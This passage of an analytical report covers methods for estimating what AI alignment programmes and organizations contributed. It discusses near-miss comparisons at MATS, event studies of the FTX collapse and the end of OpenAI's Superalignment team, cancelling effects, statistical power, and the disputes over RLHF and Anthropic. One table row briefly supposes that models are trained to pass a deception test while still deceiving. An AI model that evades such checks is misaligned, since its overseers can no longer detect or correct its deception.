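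About 120 of the 600 (20%) got an offer, but most of them were not near the cutoff. MATS found that streams almost never ranked anyone from the lowest-scoring tenths of the 600. If only 5% of those just above the cutoff got a place, then even if a place raised someone's chance of working in the field by 20 percentage points, the share working in the field would jump by only one point at the cutoff. With 50 people on each side, around 30% of whom end up in the field, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about nine points. Estimating the effect of a place requires dividing the gap by 0.05, which would turn that error into one of more than 180 points, larger than any possible effect.

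The analysis recommends a stricter floor for later cohorts, around the 30th to 40th percentile of those who now reach the final stage. This would probably make the cutoff more useful to an evaluator too, since people just above it would have a better chance of an offer.

For 2026, the line between offers and the waiting list is more promising, because crossing it greatly changed most people's chances of getting in. An evaluator could compare the last people in each stream who got offers with the first who didn't, much as Bol and colleagues did with Dutch committees. The design would still be slightly fuzzy, because a few people on the waiting list may have got in when somebody declined, and some applicants were on several streams' lists.

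There is also some evidence that applicants ranked next to each other on these lists are similar. In three earlier cohorts, information from the application explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in how mentors later rated their fellows. A coding test predicted who would get in but not how well they did afterwards. Both findings make selection look noisier than it is, because they cover only accepted applicants, who are bound to differ little after passing a hard selection. Still, they suggest that the applicant ranked 12th is seldom clearly better than the one ranked 13th.

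#### What pooling would add

Small samples still limit these comparisons. If an evaluator compared 60 people who narrowly got offers with 60 from the waiting list, and about half of them ended up in the field, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would be roughly 18 percentage points either way. The margin would be wider for smaller programmes. LASR Labs takes 12 to 16 people at a time and ARENA about 30, so neither could learn much from a single cohort.

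Several programmes could pool their data by recording how far each applicant was above or below the programme's admission cutoff. With 300 people on each side, the margin of error would shrink to about eight percentage points. The programmes would have to agree on what counts as working in the field, and the pooled average might hide the difference between a very good programme and a useless one.

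Pooling would also show how many near-misses found a place elsewhere. This is probably common, since about a fifth of the fellows in Clay's collection had been through more than one programme. Suppose a place on any fellowship raises someone's chance of working in the field by 30 percentage points, and half of those who narrowly miss MATS get into another one. The gap between applicants just above and just below MATS's cutoff will then be only 15 points. That is a fair estimate of what MATS adds while the other programmes exist. Like other counterfactual impacts, such estimates can't be added up across programmes, because each programme's estimate depends on the others being there to admit people it turns away.

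### Objections from the programmes

Kidd opposes choosing fellows by lottery, which some commenters on the audit had suggested. Mentors at MATS are volunteers who choose their own fellows, and Kidd regards them as the programme's main client. Strong mentors are much scarcer than strong fellows, and might leave if MATS assigned them people they had not picked. Randomized trials of training are possible, and the World Bank's *Decoding Bootcamps* describes one of a coding course in Medellín, Colombia. But a coding course can take anyone who qualifies, whereas a research mentor may want one particular person. MATS could address most of this objection by holding a lottery only among applicants whom a mentor considers equally good. Comparing past applicants would avoid the problem entirely, because the mentors have already chosen.

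Kidd's other main argument is that time may be short. If AI that matches humans at most tasks is only a few years away, every cohort matters. The results MATS cares about most, such as new organizations and influential research, also usually take 6 to 18 months to appear. This is a reason not to start a slow experiment now, but it doesn't apply to looking up people who applied in 2023 or 2024, whose results have already appeared.

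A member of ML4Good's team raised a more difficult problem. They agreed that the 15th-best and 16th-best applicants to a course are about equally good, but said ML4Good runs its courses mainly for the best three, who often achieve more than the other twelve combined. Regression discontinuity measures the course's effect on the 15th person. If a course adds 2 units of progress through each of twelve participants and 40 through each of the top three, the average is 9.6 units per participant, but an evaluator comparing applicants at the cutoff would find 2.

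The auditor replied that the best applicants are also the most likely to have succeeded without the programme, so the programme may make the most difference to people near the cutoff. This is plausible for getting a first job but less convincing for rare events like the founding of Apollo Research, which its founder credits to MATS. A near-miss comparison can help a funder decide whether MATS should have 130 places or 120, but not whether it should exist. Case studies of the most successful fellows are biased, but they are a better guide to that question.

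Kidd also pointed out that Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) has made several detailed investigations of MATS's impact without publishing them. On this view, the foundation's staff may be better judges than an independent evaluator, because they understand which research matters. Critics answered that choosing the best of the available grants is different from measuring what a programme caused. Outsiders also can't check whether the unpublished investigations include a comparison group. Kidd has said that an independent evaluator with the right expertise would be preferable, but that such people are very hard to hire.

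### When a whole organization disappears

To estimate an organization's contribution, an evaluator can look for a shock, an event that suddenly removes or shrinks the organization for reasons unrelated to how its research was going. Comparing it with a rejected applicant isn't an option because there is no list of applicants. Nobody can compare METR, for example, with an almost identical non-profit that narrowly failed to get its first grant.

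In an event study, the evaluator follows an outcome for several years before and after a shock, both in the affected cases and in similar cases that had no shock. The estimate is the change in the affected cases minus the change in the others. If a research topic goes from 20 papers a year to 18 after losing its leading laboratory, while similar topics go from 20 to 15, the estimated effect is +3 papers a year, even though output fell. The two groups should have moved in parallel before the shock. If they were already diverging, the shock may not have caused the later gap.

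The best-known studies of this kind in science examine what happens after scientists die. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) studied 112 leading life scientists who died suddenly while still active, excluding another 136 whose colleagues could have anticipated the death. After the sudden deaths, the scientists' co-authors published 5–8% less, adjusted for quality, and the decline lasted.

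The researchers needed to compare the co-authors of scientists who had died with carefully matched co-authors of living scientists, because collaborations tend to become more productive, peak and then fade. Part of the decline in the co-authors' output after a death might have happened anyway, and a simple before-and-after comparison would have counted all of it as an effect of the death.

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) followed whole research topics instead of co-authors. It compared 3,076 narrow topics in which 452 scientists had been working when they died with 31,142 topics led by scientists who were still alive, matched on factors such as the scientist's age and the citations of a key paper. It left out the scientists' own papers so that a death would not automatically reduce the number of papers counted.

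The number of papers on the affected topics rose by about 5.2% overall, though this estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. Papers by the dead scientist's former collaborators fell by 20.7%, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. The total could still rise because collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers. The additional papers were disproportionately likely to be highly cited, and most did not build on the dead scientist's work. Azoulay and colleagues concluded that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a leading figure. They found little sign that the leading scientists had used their influence over grants or journals to keep others out.

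Something similar could happen in alignment. If a prominent laboratory stopped working on interpretability, its partners might struggle while other people tried approaches that the laboratory had made unfashionable. An evaluator who assumed that nothing would have replaced the laboratory's papers would overstate its counterfactual impact. But the researchers warned against applying their results to fields with a different structure, and alignment has far fewer people and topics than the life sciences. It also has too few organizations for an evaluator to average over hundreds of shocks.

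#### Building a comparison for a single case

A synthetic control is a substitute for a matched comparison when only one case has had a shock. The evaluator takes several unaffected cases and finds the weighted average that best reproduces the affected case's history. The weights are usually zero or more and add up to 1. The effect in any later year is

actual outcome − weighted average of the unaffected cases

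Suppose topic X produced 10 papers in one year and 14 in the next, then lost its main laboratory. Topic P produced 8 and 10 papers in those two years, and topic Q produced 12 and 18, so an equal mix of P and Q matches X exactly. In the third year, P produced 12 and Q produced 24. The mix gives 18, but X produced only 15, so the estimated effect of losing the laboratory is −3 papers. A real study would need a much longer history, because a mix of topics can match almost any two numbers by luck.

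Abadie (2021) warns in *Using Synthetic Controls* that careless use of the method can give misleading results. Tax Policy Center's *The Synthetic Control Method as a Tool* lists several conditions for using the method, and alignment research violates at least two. First, the shock must not affect the comparison cases, but when an alignment team closes, its members tend to join other alignment teams, which then do better because of the closure. Second, the affected case must fall within the range of the others, but no mix of small non-profits resembles the alignment work of OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Research topics would make better units than organizations, but people move between topics too.

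### Three possible shocks in alignment

#### The loss of FTX money

The Future Fund was the grantmaking arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Its staff resigned on 10 November 2022 as the exchange collapsed, and many grantees never received the money they had been promised. Longterm Wiki puts the fund's commitments at about $160 million, some of which was for causes other than AI.

The collapse of FTX is the best natural experiment of the three shocks, because it was sudden and had nothing to do with the quality of anyone's research. But OpenAI released ChatGPT less than three weeks later, and the attention, recruits and money that followed make it nearly impossible to see the effect of the collapse in totals for the whole field. Technology shares had also fallen sharply that year, which left some other donors with less to give.

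Other funders also replaced part of the lost money. Open Philanthropy recommended $753,162 to help individual Future Fund grantees change their career plans, and recorded its support for affected organizations separately. Because of this replacement funding, a study of the collapse would underestimate the effect of FTX's money.

A comparison among the fund's own grantees would not be confounded by ChatGPT's release, which affected all of them. Some had received their money before November, while others had been approved but not paid. If the difference was mostly due to paperwork, the two groups should have been similar, and an evaluator could compare how many people in each were still working on alignment two years later. The comparison would be imperfect because some grantees who had been paid worried that they would have to return the money. But it would come close to showing what happens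 to a project that loses its grant, which funders care about.

#### The closing of the Future of Humanity Institute

On 16 April 2024, the University of Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute, where the philosopher Nick Bostrom and others had studied risks from advanced AI since 2005. The closure was gradual. The faculty that housed the institute froze its hiring and fundraising in 2020, and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. The Centre for the Governance of AI had left to become an independent organization in 2021, and other researchers had also gone elsewhere.

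An event study that treated April 2024 as the start would show little change, because most of the loss came earlier. One that started in 2020 would also include the effects of the pandemic and, later, of the rapid growth of AI companies and the opening of the UK's AI Safety Institute, all of which affected where such researchers worked. The case resembles the anticipated deaths that Azoulay and colleagues excluded in 2008.

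An event study would also miss most of what the institute contributed, because its books and papers stayed in circulation and many of the people it had trained stayed in the field. The field's loss after a closure reflects only what the organization would have done next, so a prize committee using that measure could badly undervalue an institute whose best work was already done.

#### The end of OpenAI's Superalignment team

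OpenAI announced the Superalignment team in July 2023 and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both left in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining members into other groups. The breakup has a clear date, but its cause is a serious problem for treating it as a natural experiment. Leike said on leaving that OpenAI had been putting new products ahead of safety. If so, those priorities may have both ended the team and affected the company's later models, and an evaluator could mistake their effect on the models for the effect of losing the team.

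Other events happened around the same time. OpenAI released GPT-4o that week, the Seoul commitments followed a week later, and Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence in June. Leike went to Anthropic, so an evaluator can't use it as an unaffected comparison for OpenAI.

Instead, an evaluator could follow the team's research topic, which was how to supervise models more capable than their supervisors. If work on it slowed at OpenAI but not elsewhere, and sped up at Anthropic after Leike arrived, that would suggest the work had moved with the people. This comparison would still be closer to a well-documented case study than a natural experiment, because it covers only one team and one move.

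## Telling no effect from effects that cancel

Suppose an evaluator finds that a research topic, a group of careers or a company's models turned out much the same with an organization as without it. The organization may have had a null effect, meaning it changed nothing through any pathway, or cancelling effects, meaning its benefits and harms add up to roughly zero.

A funder should treat an organization that has no effect differently from one whose good and bad effects cancel. If an organization causes 8 units of benefit and 8 of harm, stopping the harm would be worth 8 units, and the organization has already shown that it can do good. An organization with no effect has no harm to stop, so its funder can only hope for better work or spend the money elsewhere.

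### Where a zero can come from

A true zero can have at least five sources:

| Source | Example |
|---|---|
| No effect on any pathway | A non-profit publishes a test that nobody uses |
| Benefits and harms on different pathways | A laboratory's papers help safety teams, but its methods also help companies build stronger models sooner |
| Help to some people and harm to others | A course draws some people into alignment and puts off just as many |
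| Early gains and later losses | A test catches deceptive models until companies learn to train models that pass it and still deceive |
| Work others would have done | A team publishes a useful method that a rival was about to publish |

The second row is the usual worry about capability spillover, where safety work also makes AI systems more powerful or more profitable.

The result in the fourth row depends on when the evaluator stops counting. If the test prevents 3 units of harm a year for two years, and false confidence in it then causes 3 units a year, the net benefit is +6 after two years, zero after four and −3 after five.

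The team in the last row did useful work and harmed nobody, yet it has the same counterfactual impact as the non-profit whose test nobody used. A and B, whose training methods could replace each other, were also in this position, although they received some credit under Shapley values.

A false zero is also possible. The organization had an effect, but the study was too small to detect it.

### One sum, many possible parts

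If the pathways work independently, an organization's total effect is the sum of its effects through each of them:

total effect = e₁ + e₂ + … + eₖ

Suppose an organization adds 5 units of alignment progress through published research and 2 through the people it trains, but subtracts 7 by speeding up AI development. Its total is 5 + 2 − 7 = 0, the same as that of an organization with no effect through any of these pathways. An evaluator who measures only the total can't tell the two apart, because whatever the values of two pathways, some value of the third gives the same total.

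Each pathway effect is itself a sum over people and years, so gains and losses can also cancel within a single pathway.

Pathways also interact. If the research alone would be worth 3 units, the trained people alone 2, and both together 9, then 4 of the 9 units exist only because the people use the research. An evaluator can average what each pathway adds when counted first and when counted second, which gives the research 5 units and the people 4.

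### Separate accounts for benefits and harms

By the additivity axiom, an evaluator can divide benefits and harms separately without changing anyone's net share. Let b(S) be the benefits that the organizations in S would produce and h(S) the harms, so that v(S) = b(S) − h(S). Then

Shapley value of i = i's share of the benefits − i's share of the harms

Suppose a company needs a method from a non-profit, X, to make its models more honest. The method also makes the models more profitable, and the company uses the profits to develop dangerous models sooner. Together, X and the company produce 10 units of benefit and 10 of harm, but neither would produce any benefit or harm alone. A second non-profit, Y, has no effect on anyone.

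| | Share of benefits | Share of harms | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Company | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Y | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In this example v(S) is zero for every set of organizations. Even an evaluator who knew all the values of v could not tell X from Y, because subtracting harms from benefits removes the difference. The evaluator has to record benefits and harms separately from the start. Open Philanthropy lost the same information in its survey by averaging respondents' ratings of help and hindrance.

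Separate accounts also have a weakness, because the size of the gross figures depends on how finely the evaluator divides the effects. If a company adopts a new test worth 5 units and drops an old one worth 2, the evaluator could record a benefit of 3, or a benefit of 5 and a harm of 2. Someone who wants an organization to look controversial can keep splitting its effects until both totals are large. The net figure doesn't change, but the gross figures mean little unless the evaluator defines the pathways before assigning values to them.

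### Zero for everyone and zero on average

The claim that a programme had no effect on anyone is much stronger than the claim that it had no effect on average. If a programme assigns places at random and has no effect on anyone, the results of the people who got in and those who didn't will differ only by chance, in their spread as well as their average.

If the programme helps some people and harms others, the averages may match while the spreads differ. Variance, the square of the standard deviation, is the convenient measure here:

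variance with the programme = variance without it + variance of the effects + 2 × covariance

The covariance is positive if the programme mostly helps people who would have done well without it, and negative if it mostly helps those who would have done badly.

Suppose reviewers score each participant's research two years after the programme, and the scores would have had a standard deviation of 10 points without it. The programme raises half the participants' scores by 5 points and lowers the other half's by 5, regardless of how they would otherwise have done. The average stays the same, but the variance rises from 100 to 125, and the standard deviation from 10 to about 11.2.

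That is a small change for effects of this size. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, an evaluator would need about 630 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If the programme had instead raised everyone's score by 5 points, 63 people in each group would have been enough.

When places are assigned at random, a real difference in spread shows that the programme affected somebody, but the programme can also affect people without changing the spread. If one person would have scored 40 and another 60, and the programme raises the first score by 20 points and lowers the second by 20, the two people swap scores, and the average and spread stay the same.

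Spread doesn't help with yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether someone works in the field, which is the outcome training programmes report most often. If a share p of a group works in the field, the variance is p × (1 − p), so two groups with the same share always have the same variance. A programme that brings in 30 people and drives away 30 others would look identical to one that changed nobody's career.

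An evaluator who can predict who will gain and who will lose can do better by comparing averages within each subgroup. For example, a course might help newcomers but interrupt the work of people who already have research jobs. The evaluator needs to choose the subgroups before seeing the results, because among 20 subgroups with no real effect, on average one will pass the usual 5% test by chance.

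### When a study is too small

Researchers often express effects in standard deviations so that they can compare different outcomes. On the reviewers' scale, an effect of 0.3 standard deviations is 3 points. To detect an effect of d standard deviations by comparing two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

The 1.96 comes from accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no effect. The 0.84 comes from wanting an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% power). Detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations takes about 175 people per group, and detecting one of 0.05 takes about 6,300. The larger study would need more than ten times as many people as worked in the field in 2025.

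With 50 people per group, a study has only about a 32% chance of detecting a real effect of 0.3. If it misses the effect, somebody may report that the programme doesn't work.

An equivalence test can support the claim that an effect is too small to matter. It works in three steps:

1. Before collecting data, the evaluator chooses a margin, the largest effect that would be too small to care about.
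2. The evaluator measures the difference between the groups and calculates its 90% confidence interval.
3. If the whole interval lies between minus the margin and plus the margin, the evaluator can conclude that the effect is smaller than the margin.

The confidence interval extends about 1.645 × √(2/n) standard deviations on each side of the measured difference, where n is the number of people per group. With 50 people per group, that is 1.645 × 0.2 = 0.33. Even if the two groups have the same measured average, the interval includes effects up to about 0.33, so the study can't rule out the effect of 0.3 that it would probably have missed.

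| Effect size or margin | People per group to detect an effect this large | People per group to show the effect is smaller |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63 | 69 |
| 0.3 | 175 | 191 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 1,710 |
| 0.05 | 6,280 | 6,850 |

The last column assumes that the true effect is zero and that the evaluator wants an 80% chance of showing it is below the margin. Any nonzero effect raises the number.

A large enough study can thus show that the average effect is tiny, rather than just fail to find an effect. It still can't distinguish no effect from effects that cancel, because the average is tiny in both cases. To support a claim of no effect, the evaluator has to run a separate equivalence test on each pathway, and the organization has to pass all of them. With three independent pathways and an 80% chance of passing each test, an organization that had no effect would pass all three 51% of the time.

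Most disputes about cancelling effects in alignment concern events that happened once, such as the invention of a training method or the founding of a company. Nobody can run an experiment with 175 such events in each group, so people argue instead about the pathways through which each event could have had an effect.

### The dispute over RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) may be the clearest candidate for a contribution with both a large benefit and a large harm. In RLHF, people compare pairs of a model's answers and choose the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the first is trained to give answers that the second scores highly. Alignment researchers developed the method for language models partly to prepare for harder problems. OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT, whose success set off a race between AI companies.

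Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 until the start of 2021, defended the work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). Its main benefit, he said, was that researchers could move on to harder problems. Before 2017, most of the machine learning researchers he talked to thought that training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they took no interest in where it would eventually fail. Those failures are easier to study in a working system. More ambitious proposals, such as having two AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, also rely on many of the same techniques.

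Christiano thought that RLHF had done some harm. He guessed that his work on it and on early language models had put him among the hundred people who had sped up AI the most, though not the top ten, and had brought powerful AI closer by a few days. He argued that this harm was small because companies could have made their models nearly as useful by training them to imitate good answers.

#### How much did it speed things up?

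Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the post appeared, thought the harm was far greater. He estimated that ChatGPT had done as much to advance AI as $10 billion of investment in capabilities research, and attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF. He reasoned that total investment in AI in 2023 was $200–500 billion, and that about half of this varied from year to year. In his view, about half of that variation, or $50–125 billion, depended on which products succeeded, and ChatGPT was by far the most successful.

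Christiano first objected that estimates like this, made for every important event, would add up to far more than the total. Counterfactual impacts have the same problem. He then pointed out that his objection was flawed because, for independent causes, the variances add up rather than the effects. If investment has a standard deviation of $100 billion, a hundred independent causes could each move it by $10 billion up or down, because 100 × 10² = 100².

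Once Habryka had explained how broadly he was defining investment, they were closer than they had seemed. Christiano could accept an increase of 2–5%. They still differed about what it meant for the arrival of powerful AI:

| | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| How much sooner because of ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks | 8–16 weeks |
| How much ChatGPT's impact depended on RLHF | Little, because imitation would have worked about as well | At least half |

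Habryka's figure was higher partly because he thought the new money would go more directly into building powerful general systems, and partly because he gave some weight to the possibility of a much worse race between Google and Microsoft. Multiplying his two estimates gives at least four to eight weeks for RLHF. Christiano estimated a few days for his own part in it.

The second row is a factual question, and Christiano and Habryka both offered evidence on it. Christiano cited comparisons that found real but modest differences between two OpenAI models, one trained on good examples and the other with RLHF. Habryka pointed to the chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in February 2023, which became notorious for hostile replies. If Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, as one outside observer guessed, a company had failed to make a sellable product without the method. Christiano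 replied that Microsoft had simply trained it badly, pointing out that it repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not.

Neither comparison is conclusive. A difference that is modest in ordinary use could still be decisive when millions of people try to make a chatbot misbehave, which is what a company worries about before a launch. But the Bing case is only one product, and people could only guess how it was trained.

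#### Neutral if replaceable, harmful if not

Another commenter argued that Christiano's defence failed either way, because his work made no difference if others would have developed RLHF anyway, and did harm by advancing capabilities if they would not have.

Christiano rejected both halves. He argued that somebody would have developed RLHF eventually, but that doing it sooner and in a different way matters, as it does in most of science. He also argued that if the work did cause harm, one has to weigh that against the benefits before calling it harmful overall. He added that safety researchers had used RLHF before it had much commercial importance, and that companies would have developed it once it did.

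For example, suppose researchers had RLHF from 2018, and companies had no commercial use for it until 2022. Also suppose that each year of earlier access for researchers does 2 units of good, and each year of earlier commercial use does 8 units of harm.

| When others would have developed it | Research benefit | Commercial harm | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2021 | 6 | 0 | +6 |
| 2023 | 10 | 8 | +2 |
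| 2024 | 12 | 16 | −4 |

The commenter is right about the first and last rows, but not the two between them. Christiano's defence works best if the method was hard to replace at first but replaceable by the time companies wanted it. Habryka doubted that it was replaceable by then. He noted that no other company focused on capabilities had set up RLHF by the time of ChatGPT, except Anthropic, which he didn't count because so many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

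#### Small accelerations and later jumps

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), a reply from Conjecture, a London company that works on alignment, adds two objections. If every alignment researcher excused a small acceleration in this way, the accelerations would add up. A small early push could also have large effects later, because AI progress is roughly exponential in its early stages.

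The first objection is sound, but the second depends on whether the push is a one-off improvement or a lasting increase in the rate of growth. Suppose that capability doubles every year. A one-off improvement of 1% brings every later milestone forward by about five days, and that lead stays the same even as the gap in capability widens. If the push instead makes growth itself 1% faster, a milestone ten doublings away arrives 36 days sooner. A better training method looks more like a one-off improvement, whereas a race that permanently attracts more money would be closer to a lasting increase in growth. Habryka's worry about Google and Microsoft is therefore more serious than it would seem from the 1% alone.

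Christiano also argued that holding back RLHF would have led people to underestimate what AI could do, then invest more suddenly when they found out. He thought this later loss would cancel most of the early benefit of a delay. Conjecture answered that using up hidden potential and discovering new capabilities are the same activity. Its example was chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering. A small circle of enthusiasts knew the technique for a few years before it spread, and companies built it into their training only afterwards. Conjecture argued that progress was slower during those years, which it considered a benefit.

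Others feared that RLHF hides problems by training models not to do things that look bad, which leaves faults that are harder to see. Christiano replied that researchers can still train models without RLHF, and that if it had not existed, companies would have covered up the same problems with cruder fixes.

All the figures in the exchange concern the harm. Nobody estimated how many weeks of alignment research RLHF had saved, so we can't tell whether its net effect was positive or negative. Suppose it brought dangerous AI four weeks closer. The field gained six weeks if RLHF also put alignment ten weeks ahead, but lost two if it put alignment only two weeks ahead.

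A commenter on *A note about differential technological development*, a post about advancing protective technologies faster than dangerous ones, argued that people will tend to conclude that their own work does good. Most of the ways such work could help alignment haven't happened yet, the commenter reasoned, so people can argue either that it helps or that it harms. This is a reason to discount Christiano's assessment of his own research somewhat, although he published his reasoning and guesses, so others can dispute them.

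### The dispute over Anthropic

Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021, saying they wanted to put safety first. People who agree that advanced AI could be catastrophic disagree about whether the company has made a catastrophe more or less likely, and about nearly every way it might have done so.

The first is research. Anthropic argues that nobody can study the dangers of the strongest models without having such models. In March 2023 it wrote that its capabilities work produces the models it uses for alignment research, and that it generally does not publish the capabilities work, to avoid speeding up the field. Its supporters point to the interpretability and safety research it does publish. Critics doubt that any of this research matters enough to make up for the acceleration. They argue that interpretability has mostly explained small parts of models under artificial conditions,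 and that the company's optimism about it makes a reckless project look manageable. One employee replied that they strongly disagreed, partly because of information that isn't public and that outsiders therefore can't weigh.

The second pathway is the speed of AI development. Anthropic trained its first Claude model in the spring of 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. Supporters see this as restraint that required sacrifice. Critics reply that the restraint didn't last. In 2023 the company told investors that it planned a model ten times more capable than the strongest then available, and it released a model that could read far longer documents than ChatGPT. In October 2024 it released a model that could operate a computer. Some supporters had believed that Anthropic promised not to advance the frontier, but several employees recalled only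 a general strategy.

Critics often include GPT-3 in the charge against Anthropic, because several of Anthropic's founders led the work on it at OpenAI. They argue that no other company was ready to train language models on that scale, so the founders started the race they later said they had to join. But GPT-3 would exist even if Anthropic had never been founded, so that harm belongs in an account for the founders or for OpenAI. Anthropic's account should include only the effect of adding a strong competitor, which could be small if OpenAI and Google were already going as fast as they could, or large if they hurried because of Claude.

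An early investor in Anthropic, who also funds safety work, argued that the founders could easily have raised the same money elsewhere. If so, the investment did little harm. But this doesn't show that Anthropic itself did little harm, since the company would have existed either way.

A third pathway is through the people who build AI. A defender of the company argued that if everyone worried about AI refused to work on frontier systems, those systems would arrive almost as soon and their builders would care less about the risks. Critics think the influence goes the other way. They say the founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all voiced concern about safety, recruited engineers who shared it, and then came to depend on large investors who wanted products.

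Anthropic's leaders also hope to start a "race to the top", in which rivals copy its safety measures to keep up. The main example is its policy of requiring stronger safeguards for more dangerous capabilities, although the evidence that this policy influenced other companies is weak. Critics consider such policies weaker than the risk management used in aviation and medicine, because the company sets its own limits and can change them. In 2023 Anthropic said that it would define its fourth level of safeguards by the time its models reached the third. In May 2025 it released a model at the third level without a public definition of the fourth. The company replied that a revision in October 2024 had replaced the earlier scheme. Both accounts can be correct, since a company can loosen its rules and then follow the new ones.

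Anthropic's record on legislation has effects in both directions. In 2024 it opposed the first version of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms. It wanted the state to penalize companies after a catastrophe instead of enforcing standards beforehand, arguing that nobody yet knew the right standards. Critics say this weakened the bill and helped its opponents. After lawmakers amended the bill, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to the governor in cautious support, but the governor vetoed the bill. In 2025 Amodei publicly opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, and even a severe critic called this a major contribution.

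### Which disagreements are about facts

Many of these disagreements are about facts that nobody can establish at present. People disagree about whether imitation would have served companies as well as RLHF, how soon others would have developed RLHF, whether rivals sped up because of Claude, and whether they wrote better safety policies because of Anthropic's. Even "slower is better," which may sound like a value, mostly depends on whether a delay now would lead to a more sudden jump later.

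Other disagreements would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts, such as how responsible a company is for harm that someone else would have caused anyway. Suppose a company does safety work that produces 6 units of benefit and that nobody else would do. It also joins a race that causes 6 units of harm if either it or a rival takes part, and the rival takes part regardless. The company's counterfactual impact is +6. Its Shapley value is +3, which is the full benefit minus half the harm. Someone who holds every participant in a harmful race fully responsible would give the company a total of zero. The right figure for a funder choosing between two worlds is +6, but a person deciding whom to praise or blame could reasonably use any of the three.

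People also disagree about the burden of proof. Christiano weighs harms against benefits as best he can, while Conjecture would allow alignment researchers to advance capabilities only if the case for it were overwhelming. Conjecture takes this position partly because money and prestige encourage people to find arguments for going faster, and partly because of a judgement about whether wrongly advancing capabilities or wrongly holding back would be worse.

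People also disagree about what to count when judging an organization's contribution. In November 2024 Anthropic agreed with Palantir and Amazon to give US defence and intelligence agencies access to its models. Some critics believe that a company committed to safety should never supply an army, while Amodei has argued that democracies need to set the terms on which powerful AI is introduced. Measuring the agreement's effect on alignment research would not narrow this disagreement.

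Finally, people may give harms more weight than benefits of the same size. If w is that weight, then

overall value = benefits − w × harms

If the benefits are 6 units and the harms are 4, someone who weighs them equally gets a net effect of +2, and someone who counts harms double gets −2. Better evidence could change both estimates, but when benefits and harms are close, the sign of the net effect would still depend on the weight given to harms.

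## What data the field would need

If someone had written down in 2017 how soon other groups were likely to develop RLHF, Christiano and Habryka could have relied on more than their own guesses years later. Most methods for attributing progress don't have enough records like this, which would have taken little effort to make at the time.

The table lists what each method needs, with rough guesses at the staff time involved. The guesses are based on assumed times of 15 minutes to look up one person's career and 15 minutes for an expert to judge what one set of organizations could have achieved.

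| Method | Records it needs | Who holds them | Do they exist? | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual impact | Forecasts made before a project; what employers and funders would have done otherwise | Funders, employers | Hardly any | Two hours per forecaster per project; five minutes per hire |
| Shapley values | Who did each part of the work; estimates for smaller sets of organizations | Research teams, expert panels | Author lists only | One day per expert for a result with five contributors |
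| Contribution analysis | Dated drafts, memos, records of advice | AI companies, governments, non-profits | Yes, mostly private | Several weeks per case |
| Tracing papers | Papers, references, acknowledgements | Publishers, public archives | Yes | A few weeks, mostly checking |
| Tracing people | Job histories, including those of people who left | Programmes, employers, career websites | In part | 15 minutes per person |
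| Near-miss comparisons | Applicant scores, cutoffs, later careers | Training programmes, funders | Scores yes, careers in part | 15 minutes per person, plus legal advice |
| Event studies | Staff, spending and output by topic and year | Funders, research organizations | In part | One or two months per study |
| Separate accounts of benefits and harms | A log of capability spillovers | AI companies, researchers | Hardly any | A few hours a year per organization |

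### A precedent from university payrolls

UMETRICS, run by the Institute for Research on Innovation & Science (IRIS) at the University of Michigan, links the payrolls of American research universities to what the people on them did later. The 2024 release covers 45 universities, 580,000 research awards worth $192 billion, and wages for about 985,000 people (IRIS 2024). Four more universities joined in 2025 (IRIS 2026).

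Each university sends in plain text files once a year. IRIS's *For Current Members* lists up to nine, on subjects such as awards, investigators, employees and suppliers. The US Census Bureau then matches the employees to its own records, gives each person an anonymous code and removes the names. IRIS's *Membership FAQ* gives a match rate of about 75% with names alone and over 96% when the month and year of birth are added.

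IRIS's *Membership Guide* (2025) lists an annual fee of $25,000 per university and about 40 hours of work for the first submission. If the 67 active technical safety organizations each spent 40 hours, the total would be about 2,700 hours, or a year and a half of one person's time, which seems manageable. The fee would be hard to justify for an organization with nine staff, so a funder would probably have to pay it.

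Payroll records include people who are missing from author lists. *Women are credited less in science than men* (Ross, Glennon and colleagues, 2022) compared 128,859 people on university research teams with the articles and patents those teams produced. Only 17% were named as an author or inventor, with rates of 46% for faculty and 9% for research staff. Not everyone on a payroll deserves authorship, but even after adjusting for job title, time worked and team, women were 13% less likely than men to be named on a given article. Engineers at an alignment non-profit could be left off publications in much the same way.

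UMETRICS can also follow people into companies. In *Building better intelligence about investments in artificial intelligence*, Lane, Owen-Smith and Weinberg started with 3,143 researchers who had led National Science Foundation (NSF) grants and presented at major AI conferences. They used grant spending to link these researchers to over 46,000 other people, about 30,000 of them students and trainees. A pilot project in Ohio links such people to state employment records. It cost $4.5 million over three years, according to IRIS (2024), and IRIS's *Expanding the Industries of Ideas* describes a $10 million extension to New Jersey and then to eight to ten more states.

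One of the pilot's findings shows how easily people could misuse such data. NSF reports that in Cincinnati, the average person in an "AI-exposed" health care or social assistance job earns 2.12 times as much as someone elsewhere in the sector. An employer counts as AI-exposed if it has hired at least one person with an AI research background. A large hospital is more likely to have done that than a small care home, and it probably already paid better.

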